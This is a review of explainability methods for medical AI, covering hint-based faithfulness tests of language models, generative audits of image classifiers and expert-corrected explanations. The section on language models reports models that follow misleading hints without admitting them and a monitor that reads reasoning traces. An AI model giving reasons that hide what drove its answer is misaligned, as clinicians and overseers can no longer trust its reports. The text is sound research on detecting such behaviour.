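A heatmap may highlight the wrong place because the method misidentified the area the model used, or because the model really did use that area, in which case the heatmap is accurate. In *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics*, Bobes-Bascarán, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) scored explanations of pancreatic cancer treatment models by their similarity to expert opinion and clinical guidelines. A method that concealed a model's shortcut would score higher on this kind of measure than one that revealed it.

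### Written reasons from language models

Researchers test a language model's written reasons by adding a misleading hint to the question, since there is no heatmap to delete or randomise. They record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint such as "the correct answer is B", where B is wrong. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and reasons that don't mention the hint leave out part of why the model chose B.

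Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When given a wrong hint, the models chose the hinted answer 74%, 80% and 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a deletion test. Each reasoning step had to quote the passage of the question it relied on, and they blacked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could have used a passage and still given the same answer without it. They also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but this compares rates from different sets of questions. ChatGPT's rate of improvement is based on the eight questions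 it had originally got wrong. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

Models trained to reason at length before answering produce both a reasoning trace and a final answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these reasoning models mention hints more often than other models do. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 of them on general and scientific questions, and the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning admitted the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found an admission in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. These rates depend on how cases are classified, and three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

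The largest medical test so far has the same gap. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a misleading cue, either a false clinical claim or a bare assertion of a wrong answer, to 8,627 questions. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, chose the wrong answer 21% of the time after the false claim and 49% after the assertion. The cues had far less effect when they came from a patient instead of an authority. On a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's responses didn't mention the assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of the responses that omitted it gave the wrong answer. The two open models in the study mentioned the cues in most of their traces, but OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full traces.

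Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They tested three small models, and the hint test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. In some of those cases, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer, which shows that the reasoning still mattered. When they sampled one model up to 16 times per question, the chance that at least one attempt mentioned a professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. Hints hidden in the formatting stayed unmentioned however often they sampled. A clinician usually reads only one response, which may leave out a hint that other attempts would mention.

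Linzmayer and Elhadad's study partly supports the objection. They took 40 traces in which a small model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the fragment to the same question without the cue, and let the model finish. The fragments alone often led to the wrong answer. When the original cue was a false clinical claim, the wrong answer became as likely as not once the fragment included about a third of the trace. When the cue was a bare assertion, this took about 70% of the trace. The written reasoning therefore passed on the cue's influence, though a reader could not have told where that influence came from.

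A second AI model can look for signs of such influence. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, a monitor that read an open model's full trace, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted answers while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. It caught at most 32% when it read only final responses. The researchers wrote the guidance after studying the same data, so both figures are probably optimistic.

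## Expert audits of what medical image models have learned

A heatmap of an eye photograph can highlight the eyelid, but it cannot show whether the model relied on the colour of the skin, its texture or the make-up on it. In 2023 two research teams tried to identify such features with image generators. To review a model as a whole, they produced counterfactual versions of many medical images and asked experts to describe what had changed.

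Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google examined models for eye and chest images in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024). DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint from May 2023, which was published in a journal that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Lead author Alex DeGrave said in *More than skin deep* (2024), a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School, that the aim was to help prevent AI failures that could influence medical decisions. His team had also tried three heatmap methods, which sometimes suggested that a classifier may focus on the lesion (the mole or spot being assessed), but nothing more.

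### Eight classifiers and 42 attributes

Lang and colleagues first trained classifiers for eight tasks on three types of image. Doctors already do some of these tasks from such images, such as spotting a cataract, but are not trained to do others, such as telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. In the table, the AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it, so 50% is no better than guessing.

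| Image | Task | AUC | Attributes found | Attributes the panel discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 87.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Outer eye | High blood sugar | 70.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 79.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 93.9% | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 70.8% | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 77.8% | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 96.9% | 8 | 3 |
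| Chest X-ray | Black race | 96.1% | 9 | 3 |

The team meant to use only classifiers with an AUC of about 80% or more, since there is little point in explaining a classifier that has learned little. Four of the eight scored below that, and the ones for blood sugar and smoking were close to 70%.

The next step was to train an image generator, called StylEx, to work with each classifier. An encoder compresses a real image into a list of numbers, and the generator rebuilds the image from them. Lang and colleagues give the training objective in the supplement to their 2023 preprint:

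$$\min_{E,G}\;\max_{D}\;\bigl(L_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{cls}}\bigr)$$

*E* is the encoder and *G* the generator. *D* is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones, and *L*<sub>adv</sub> rewards the generator when *D* mistakes its images for real ones. *L*<sub>rec</sub> measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original. *L*<sub>cls</sub> measures how much the classifier's output for the rebuilt image differs from its output for the original. An ordinary generator could drop a faint detail that hardly affects how the image looks, but *L*<sub>cls</sub> penalises the omission if the classifier relies on that detail.

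The researchers then searched the generator's 5,952 internal controls, each of which changes some aspect of the image. They discarded 2,048 that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They turned each remaining control up and down on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's output moved by more than 0.15. To pass, a control usually had to move the output that much in about 10% of the images in both classes, or 20% in one class, although the team adjusted the cut-off by hand for each classifier. It also had to move the output in a consistent direction. The 42 controls that passed are the attributes in the table.

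At this stage, an attribute is an unnamed change in a picture that alters a model's output, and a person still has to decide what the change is.

### What the panel made of them

The X-ray panel consisted of a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists who study social influences on health, a specialist in how people use computers, and a scientist with experience across medical specialities. For the eye images, two ophthalmologists took the radiologist's place. The members watched animations of five images in which a single attribute grew and shrank, with the classifier's prediction shown alongside. The clinicians wrote notes first, and the social scientists read them and added their own. Each member then reviewed all the notes alone before the group met. Written prompts covered hospital rooms, cameras, neighbourhoods and government policy as well as biology. The members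 did not have to agree.

**Eyeliner and haemoglobin.** Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The engineers had noted only "eye makeup". A medical expert pointed out that women wear it more often than men and have lower haemoglobin, so the eyeliner probably gave the classifier information about the patient's sex. The team could check part of this idea because they had also trained the same classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner went with a higher predicted chance that the patient was female. The social scientists added that eyeliner might also indicate age, and that the effect could differ on darker skin or with other colours of makeup.

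The panel suggested repeating the analysis on men and women separately. Running the existing classifier on women alone would not be enough, since it would probably still respond to eyeliner. A new classifier trained only on women would be less likely to do so. The original classifier had also learned a recognised sign of anaemia, less visible blood vessels in the membrane that covers the white of the eye, so it could classify many patients correctly while relying partly on their make-up.

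Corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea, becomes more common with age, and average blood sugar also tends to rise with age. The medical experts first saw this attribute without knowing whether it raised or lowered the model's prediction. They expected a thicker ring to go with high blood sugar, but a thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar.

Researchers who knew the dataset helped to find a likely reason, which an ophthalmologist could not have worked out from the photographs alone. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease in Los Angeles, which referred patients elsewhere once their disease was serious enough. Those patients tended to have the highest blood sugar, so the older people who remained were healthier than older people with diabetes in general. The team checked how blood sugar and rates of eye disease varied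 with age in the data, and the results supported this explanation. The reversal resembles the one for age in Carriero and colleagues' simulated hospital.

**Exposure of chest X-rays.** Darker X-rays raised the predicted chance of an abnormality. The panel thought this might be because of portable machines, which staff bring to the bedside of patients too ill to stand. Exposure varies more in portable X-rays than in standard ones, so a badly exposed image may be a sign that the patient is sick, regardless of how the lungs look. A switch from film to digital images or a change in hospital procedure could also have contributed. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for portable and standard X-rays.

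The article is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. The results section describes overexposed, darker images, but the abstract and discussion attribute the higher predictions to underexposure. The panel's explanation would fit either version, because the panel noted that bedside X-rays can be overexposed or underexposed. This makes the explanation less convincing, since it did not predict which result the team would find.

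**Bones and race.** The classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black when the bones stood out more clearly in the X-ray. The radiologist suggested bone density as an explanation, since studies have reported that it differs on average among racial groups. The social scientists replied that nutrition, environmental exposure and other influences missing from the dataset could produce such a difference. The panel cited the history of racism in medical research as a reason for caution, and concluded that the X-rays could not show whether the difference was biological. If the radiologist had worked alone, the written finding might have been that Black patients have denser bones, which a reader could easily take as a fact about biology.

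In their discussion, Lang and colleagues go further and write that associations with race do not represent a biological phenomenon. This claim follows from their view of race as a social category, and the images provide no evidence for or against the claim.

**Collarbones and race.** Higher collarbones lowered the predicted chance that the patient was Black. The panel expected the opposite from its general knowledge. Collarbones tend to appear higher on bedside X-rays, which technicians usually take from front to back, and the panel thought these would be more common among Black patients, who have higher hospital admission rates in the United States. But in this dataset, front-to-back images made up 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays and 75.9% of White patients'. This difference could explain the result, although Lang and colleagues call for further investigation.

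### Attributes nobody could explain

For some attributes, the experts could see the image change in the animation but could not describe the change clearly or give a reason for it. Such an attribute still affects the classifier, and might reflect a new sign of disease or a fault in the camera.

The panel discussed only 15 of the 42 attributes, for lack of time. One expert for each type of image chose them, preferring attributes that were easy to see, did not repeat one another and looked realistic, judged partly by whether the change seemed physiologically plausible. This made the list easier to discuss, but it may have removed the strangest attributes, which an auditor looking for shortcuts would most want to examine. The examples in the article therefore cannot show what proportion of the classifiers' signals were medically sound.

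A few of the 15 could be discoveries. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted chance of high blood sugar, and the panel suggested as an explanation disease of the oil glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes. The panel also listed make-up, medication and irritants as possible reasons. Lang and colleagues say the mechanisms need more research and that the finding does not support using pale eyelids alone for screening.

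They also write that their method "was not designed to assess causality". A prediction model does not account for whether a supposed cause came before its effect. They warn that the current workflow may not explain why a model produced a particular output for a particular patient.

### Skin cancer classifiers under blinded review

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers, a mix of research models and consumer products. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier from 2017, and SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 competition. ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a product that later received European approval, and Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. Each had to distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes such as moles, but none did so satisfactorily on 282 clinic photographs that could not have been in their training data.

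The team trained ten generators, two for each classifier. One of each pair was for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument held against the skin, and the other was for ordinary photographs. Each generator turned a real image into a "benign" version and a "malignant" version, on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. In principle, any difference between the two versions influenced the classifier.

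That inference fails if the generator also changes features that the classifier does not use. To test whether this could happen, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on ordinary images, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The existing technique, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, changed the dot along with the lesion. An auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the dot, which was not in the classifier's training images.

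The fault lay in the discriminator, which compared each generated image with real images that had received the same prediction. Malignant versions therefore had to resemble typical melanoma images in every respect, including the dot. The team changed the discriminator to compare generated images with real images of all kinds, and the new generator did not alter the dot.

Two dermatologists, both members of the research team, then compared the pairs independently. DeGrave's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes the procedure and its limits more fully than the preprint. The software shuffled the pairs from all five classifiers and placed the malignant version on the left or right at random. This blinding matters because a dermatologist who knew which image had the higher score might look harder for signs of cancer in it. For each pair, the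 dermatologists chose the image more likely to show a melanoma and typed every difference they noticed. After each had judged 100 pairs, the team grouped their phrases into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to.

The thesis measures how often each dermatologist and each classifier chose the same image with Cohen's κ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of pairs on which they agreed and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance, about 0.5 for two images in random order. If a dermatologist and a classifier agreed on 80% of pairs, κ would be (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. In DeGrave's results, the classifiers generally agreed with the dermatologists, but κ was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. This means the dermatologists chose the image that ModelDerm rated benign more often than chance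 would predict. Scanoma had the best agreement on both types of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. A hospital that chose a classifier because its reasons matched those of its doctors could therefore have ended up with a less accurate one.

The dermatologists typically agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction. They differed in how often they noted it, so DeGrave advises against fine-grained comparisons of how much each attribute matters.

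For every classifier, the dermatologists noted darker lesions more often than any other difference, and they did so in most pairs. All the classifiers treated darkness as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images. More colours also tended to raise the predicted risk. The surrounding skin had less consistent effects. Hair on it usually went with benign predictions in dermoscopic images but sometimes with malignant ones in photographs. Brown spots raised the predicted risk for some classifiers and lowered it for others.

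The counterfactuals also helped the team examine individual mistakes. Scanoma wrongly flagged a benign lesion that was dark and had an irregular network of pigment, and the dermatologists said they would have taken a biopsy too. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the counterfactual version it classified correctly had a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair on the surrounding skin. A dermatologist would not normally expect a lighter lesion to be more dangerous.

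### Changing the colour of 20,260 images

Dermatologists often noted a pinker background in the dermoscopic pairs, including 42% of those for SIIM-ISIC. The tint often covered the whole image evenly, which suggested lighting or camera settings more than inflamed skin.

Colour is easier to change by itself than most skin features. DeGrave and colleagues converted all 20,260 dermoscopic images to a colour system that separates lightness from hue, shifted the hue by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. This test did not involve the generators or the dermatologists, so it could have contradicted the earlier findings, but it matched them. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower risk scores, and Scanoma gave them higher ones.

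DeepDerm's score fell by 0.17 on average, the largest average change for any classifier. With a threshold of 0.50, a fall of that size would move the same lesion from 0.60, which counts as malignant, to 0.43, which counts as benign. This is a practical problem for a phone app, whose users take photographs both under bathroom lights and in sunshine.

The experiment confirmed one attribute on the list. The team found no reliable way to add or remove most of the others, such as an irregular pigment network, without changing something else in the image. The evidence for those attributes still depends on the generators and on what two people saw.

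### Skin tone or lighting

In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it always appeared in the malignant version. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on images of light skin. In some pairs the darkening was limited to a shadow or the edge of the lesion, but in others it covered all the visible skin.

The classifiers may treat dark skin itself as a sign of cancer, or they may respond to dim lighting or a short exposure. In the second case, the effect could still differ by skin tone, because manufacturers have often designed cameras to expose light skin correctly at the expense of dark skin. Earlier research found that skin classifiers perform worse on darker skin, and either explanation could contribute to that.

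The preprint claims that the audit uncovered this bias without looking for it. The thesis reports further experiments in which the team changed the brightness of the images, and the conclusions varied considerably depending on how they changed it. In the thesis, DeGrave writes only that the counterfactuals suggest several ways unequal performance could arise.

Better software may not resolve the question, since a darker photograph of a light-skinned person and a normal photograph of a darker-skinned person can have similar pixel values. Photographing the same lesions at several light levels would help, because skin tone would stay the same and any change in the score would come from the lighting. Comparing people with different skin tones under controlled lighting could test whether skin tone affects the score, if the lesions were similar.

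### Explaining an association and testing a feature

Lang and colleagues' panel mainly produced hypotheses about why a feature and a label go together. It reasoned much like the doctors who attributed the asthma rule to earlier care, and most of its suggestions remain just as untested. The reversed arcus effect and the eyeliner are partial exceptions, because the team had data to check them.

DeGrave and colleagues were more concerned with whether a classifier uses a feature than with why. They established that it uses the pink tint, and they guess that this is because images from different sources had different tints. A panel that included someone who knew how the image collections were assembled might have traced the tint to particular clinics or cameras.

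An audit could combine the two approaches. To test the effect of eyeliner, researchers could photograph the same people with and without it on the same day. Their haemoglobin would hardly change, so a consistent change in the prediction would have to come from the make-up. DeGrave describes a similar study of skin cancer, in which researchers drew on patients' skin with surgical ink and compared a classifier's outputs before and after. They found that the classifier, a product with European approval, relied partly on the ink. The test used a pen and a camera rather than an image generator, but someone had to suspect the ink first.

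The remedy depends on why a model uses a feature as well as on which feature it uses. Lang and colleagues mention asking patients to remove make-up before a photograph, but note that the system's eventual users may not want to. If the model uses eyeliner only as a sign of the patient's sex, retraining on more balanced data might work better. Neither team changed a model and then measured whether it made fewer errors.

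### Small panels, blind spots and cost

Both audits relied on few people. One radiologist interpreted the chest X-rays for the Google panel. Six of the article's authors took part in the panel sessions, and Google funded the study and helped design it. Some of the people who judged whether the attributes made sense had therefore built the method and had an interest in its success. The dermatologists in the other audit were also authors, but blinding limited how much their expectations could affect the results.

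Two readers are too few to show how much dermatologists would vary. DeGrave notes that specialists in dermoscopy may focus on the patterns they learned in training, and that other experts might have grouped the free-text descriptions differently. One description changed between versions of the audit. The preprint says that Scanoma and ModelDerm responded to "more textured skin", such as skin grooves, while the thesis calls this feature reticulation, a net-like pattern. The two descriptions could suggest different things to a doctor, although the images had not changed.

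Experts can also mistake a real sign for a shortcut. The preprint points out that brown spots on the surrounding skin are not in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma. A later study, cited in the thesis, found sun damage around melanomas more often than around harmless moles. It also found that attention to sun damage improved doctors' diagnosis of actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin condition. A team that had removed the brown spots from its training images on expert advice might have discarded useful information.

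The experts never see some other features. DeGrave suspects that the generators seldom change the size of a lesion, because similar generators handle large changes of shape poorly. Rare objects such as stitches hardly appear in the data. The method also cannot show how two attributes work together, for example whether redness matters only when a lesion is pale. StylEx works well on standardised images such as X-rays but can perform poorly on skin photographs, where background, distance and angle vary, so the Google procedure would not transfer easily to the phone apps.

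Computing took the most time. Each of DeGrave and colleagues' ten generators took between a week and a month to train on one graphics processor, and each of Lang and colleagues' took eight days on four specialised chips. The dermatologists in DeGrave and colleagues' study took about 30 minutes for every 20 pairs. With 192 starting images and five classifiers, there were 960 pairs, or roughly 24 hours of work for each dermatologist. That is modest for a product that thousands of people may use, although a hospital would have to repeat much of the work for each new version.

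An auditor also needs access to the model. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the two phone classifiers from the apps' installation files, but the developers of several other prominent systems refused to share theirs. The makers of ModelDerm withheld their latest version because they planned to sell it, so the audit covers the 2018 version. The apps may well have changed since 2023, but the team published its code and the generators it had trained, so anyone who can obtain a newer classifier can run the same test.

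## Systems in which experts correct the explanations

Neither of the two image audits ended with a corrected model. Other teams have built validation loops in which an expert's objection does lead to a change, but the benefit to patients depends on what the developers change. Suppose a neurologist reviews the depression tool from the invented example and objects that a still face should not count towards depression in a man with Parkinson's disease. The developers have three options:

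- Change the training data, for example by adding recordings of people who have Parkinson's disease but no depression, and train the tool again.
- Change the model, for example by penalising its reliance on facial movement.
- Change only the explanation, so that the report no longer lists the still face.

If they change only the explanation, the man's score remains 0.70 and his still face contributes 0.25 of it. The neurologist sees a more sensible report, but the tool keeps making the same mistake.

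### Medical rules for an insulin explanation

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed the explanation of the insulin doses their deep-learning model recommends for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. In December 2022, they deployed the model at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, where doctors can open a list of the ten most important reasons for each recommended dose.

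The list comes from the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index, a variant of the Shapley value that assigns credit to pairs of features as well as single ones. Pairs matter here because a high glucose reading means something different after a large dose of insulin than after a small one.

During development, three board-certified experts judged whether each listed feature was relevant to the dose and whether its effect had the right direction and a reasonable size. They worked with the engineers to turn their objections into mathematical rules until the panel agreed that the explanations matched "medical common sense". Some rules concern direction. For example, a rise in blood glucose should not appear as a reason for less insulin. Other rules favour the glucose reading most relevant to the hours when the insulin acts, or reduce the emphasis on missing records.

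One rule covers combinations of glucose and insulin. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 the day before, and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation showed this combination as lowering the new recommended dose, which the experts considered wrong, and the final explanation showed it as raising the dose. The recommendation stayed the same because the rules do not affect the dosing model.

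Like SHAP, the software runs the dosing model on many copies of the patient's record with some features replaced. It then looks for a list of effects, *α*, that reproduces those doses:

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\bigl(\langle\alpha,x_m\rangle-y_m\bigr)^2+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,C_k(\alpha)$$

Here *x<sub>m</sub>* records which features copy *m* kept, and *y<sub>m</sub>* is the model's dose for that copy. ⟨*α*, *x<sub>m</sub>*⟩ adds up the effects of the features and pairs that remain. The weight *w<sub>m</sub>* is largest for copies that keep nearly all the features or almost none. *C<sub>k</sub>*(*α*) measures how badly the explanation breaks rule *k*, and *λ<sub>k</sub>* sets the penalty for breaking it. (He and colleagues print the bracket without the square, but the calculation needs it, since otherwise a large negative error would count as an improvement.)

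The first sum pulls the explanation towards the model, and the second towards medical opinion. Suppose that a pair of features lowers the model's dose by 0.5 units, but a rule forbids a negative effect. If this were the only item, the software might minimise (*α* + 0.5)² plus *λ* times the amount by which *α* falls below zero. Without a penalty, *α* is −0.5, which matches the model's effect. With *λ* = 0.4, it is −0.3. With *λ* = 1 or more, it is 0, and the item disappears from the list even though the model still lowers the dose by 0.5 units.

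### How experts rated the result

Three endocrinologists compared the original and final explanations for 40 cases, half of them from other hospitals, without knowing which version they were reading. They chose the three features they thought should matter most to each dose, and He and colleagues counted how many of these were among the software's top ten. They also decided by majority vote whether each listed item was correct.

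| Measure | Original | With medical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' chosen features found in the top ten | 58.6% | 80.6% |
| Items with a relevant feature | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Items with a relevant feature and the right direction | 63.3% | 79.8% |
| Items with the right feature, direction and size | 52.5% | 74.3% |

The rules clearly worked as intended. However, the "right" direction in these ratings is the one doctors expect, which may differ from the one in the model. An item that failed may have accurately reported something odd in the model, as may a heatmap that misses the area a radiologist would mark.

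He and colleagues do not say whether the three raters were the same experts who had shaped the rules. If so, they were rating the results of their own corrections, and not knowing which version they were rating would not have changed their views on what a good explanation contains. Even a new panel would probably have relied on much the same guidelines.

### Eight doctors and a faulty explanation

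He and colleagues also asked eight doctors to choose insulin doses for 40 cases. Four were junior, with one to three years of experience, and four were more senior. All eight worked first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation, with at least a week between rounds. The reference was a dose agreed on by three specialists.

| | No AI | Dose alone | Dose and explanation |
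|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the reference dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The doctors were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation than without AI. This improvement came from the junior doctors, while the senior doctors' accuracy changed little. Confidence rose in both groups.

The doctors' accuracy did not differ significantly between seeing the dose alone and seeing it with its explanation, so the experiment does not establish that the explanation made them more accurate. All the doctors also saw the same cases, with the conditions in the same order, so practice may have helped them by the third round. He and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have had a minor effect, but still suggest that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. Among senior doctors, adding the explanation raised confidence significantly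 but changed accuracy only modestly, which would be a problem if they were already confident enough.

For ten cases, He and colleagues deliberately made the explanation faulty by shuffling the features and their effects into new pairs. Experts checked that none of the new explanations described a rare but plausible situation. The researchers kept the model's recommended dose and did not tell the doctors about the change. They measured the benefit of AI assistance with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. The faulty explanations weakened and even reversed this benefit, and junior doctors were the most vulnerable.

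This result shows that the doctors read the explanations and were affected by their content. Whether they were harmed is less clear, since part of the fall in the score could be lower confidence, which is a sensible reaction to nonsense. The experiment also left out two comparisons that matter more for the medical rules. No doctor worked with the original explanations, so we don't know whether the corrected ones are better. And no condition paired a deliberately wrong dose with a medically reasonable explanation, the situation where a doctor most needs a warning.

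### Does the corrected explanation still describe the model?

The main objection to this design is that it can remove the items that would alert a doctor to a fault. Doctors discovered the asthma problem in the 1990s because they saw a rule they disagreed with. If the team had required every explanation to show asthma as a danger, the doctors would have approved the explanations while the model kept giving patients with asthma low risk scores.

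The rule about missing records carries a similar risk. Staff may skip a test because a patient seems well, so a model can learn to use the missing result as a shortcut. A reviewer would want to know about this shortcut, but the rule makes it less likely to appear in the explanation.

The insulin study itself shows some sign of a conflict. Before adding the rules, He and colleagues ran SHAP and another attribution method, integrated gradients, on the dosing model. According to both methods, earlier insulin doses were crucial, and glucose was unimportant for some types of insulin. The researchers concluded that the methods needed improvement. Another possibility is that the model largely repeats the previous dose, which would work well for stable patients and badly for someone whose condition had suddenly changed. In the main dataset, the rule about relevant glucose readings raised the share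 of those readings in the explanations from 30.9% to 65.4%. The dosing model had not changed, so the explanations with and without the rule cannot both be right about how much it used those readings.

He and colleagues defend the rules by arguing that they come from guidelines and established knowledge, not from one doctor's opinion, and that explanations contradicting medical knowledge can confuse or mislead users. They say the rules narrow the possible explanations to those that professionals find acceptable. This could be harmless if many explanations fitted the model almost equally well. With 50 features, the formula has 2,550 effects to estimate, so there may be many such explanations.

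The researchers could easily test this defence by comparing the first sum in the formula, which measures how badly the explanation fits the model, with and without the rules. If the rules hardly raised it, they would be choosing between explanations that fit almost equally well. The main article reports neither that comparison nor a deletion test of the final explanations. The closest check is an analysis of permutation importance, which shuffles one feature among patients and measures how much worse the model performs. He and colleagues found that earlier insulin doses were influential, which they call generally consistent with their explanations. But the analysis compares overall rankings, so it cannot show whether the individual items that the rules altered are true of the model.

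The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites the study as an example of making complex diabetes algorithms more transparent. The evidence so far supports only the claim that the explanations became more acceptable to endocrinologists. A hospital could learn more from the same rules by calculating the explanation without applying them, then sending engineers a list of every item that breaks a rule.

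### Penalising what experts reject

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, also added a penalty to a formula, but theirs changes the model. An expert marks the features that should be irrelevant to a case, and training then minimises

$$L(\theta)=\text{prediction error}+\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

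*A<sub>nd</sub>* is 1 if the expert has rejected feature *d* for case *n*, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities, *ŷ*, respond to a small change in that feature. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. Ross and colleagues adjust *θ*, the model's weights, so the expert's corrections change its predictions, whereas the software by He and colleagues adjusts *α*, the explanation, and leaves the model fixed.

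A test of the method used images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary model classified 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% when the data had no squares. Penalising reliance on the squares restored accuracy to the level without squares.

The strength of the penalty, *λ*<sub>1</sub>, is difficult to choose. Developers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on data held back from training, but those data may contain the same shortcut, so a model may score well by using it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising *λ*<sub>1</sub> until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error.

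Medical images have been a harder test. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, used images in which disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray, and changed that correlation between training and testing. Penalties based on regions drawn by experts improved the models' performance under this change. But the models whose heatmaps agreed best with the experts' regions did not reliably perform best on new data. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of a failure may not always lie in a particular part of the image. The pink tint in the skin cancer audit is an example, because it covered both the lesion and the skin around it, so no outline drawn by a dermatologist could have excluded it.

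They also scrambled all the pixels outside the marked region in the training images. In an artificial task with a decoy in the corner, the resulting model classified new images well, but its heatmaps still highlighted the decoy, so a reviewer who relied on them would have rejected a working model.

Recent work has mostly refined the penalty:

- Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 models on chest X-rays to keep their Grad-CAM heatmaps inside boxes drawn by radiologists. The heatmaps matched the boxes better, and accuracy stayed about the same.
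- *Learning To Focus* (2026) asks only that most of a model's attention fall on the relevant anatomy, so that useful signs elsewhere can still count.
- *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports a significant improvement on new images when experts had explained only five of 50 training images.

A better heatmap is weak evidence of a better model in such studies, because the training directly rewards better heatmaps. Bobes-Bascarán and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered trained models so that popular explanation methods gave different results, with little change in accuracy. A network trained to produce heatmaps that experts approve might likewise learn to do so while still relying on its shortcut. Good performance on X-rays from a hospital where the shortcut fails would be stronger evidence.

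*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) replaces the expert with AI agents. It uses a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and training data in which every patient with the condition also has a chest drain, so the classifier can detect the drain as a shortcut. The agents examine the parts of X-rays where one of the model's internal features responds most strongly, and score the feature from 0 (clear evidence of disease) to 10 (a clear shortcut).

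### Editing a readable model

Clinicians can correct a model more directly if they can read it. A generalised additive model, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia in 2015, has the form

$$\text{risk score}=b+f_{\text{age}}(\text{age})+f_{\text{temperature}}(\text{temperature})+\dots$$

Here *b* is a constant, and each *f* is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the prediction. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, a tool that lets a user select part of a curve and flatten, smooth or delete it. Because the curve is part of the model as well as the explanation, editing it changes the model.

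A physician and three researchers used the tool on the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, which gave patients with asthma an average risk instead of a reduced one. Wang and colleagues call this a conservative edit because asthma may well increase the risk. The 2015 model also treated chronic lung disease as protective, which would need a separate edit.

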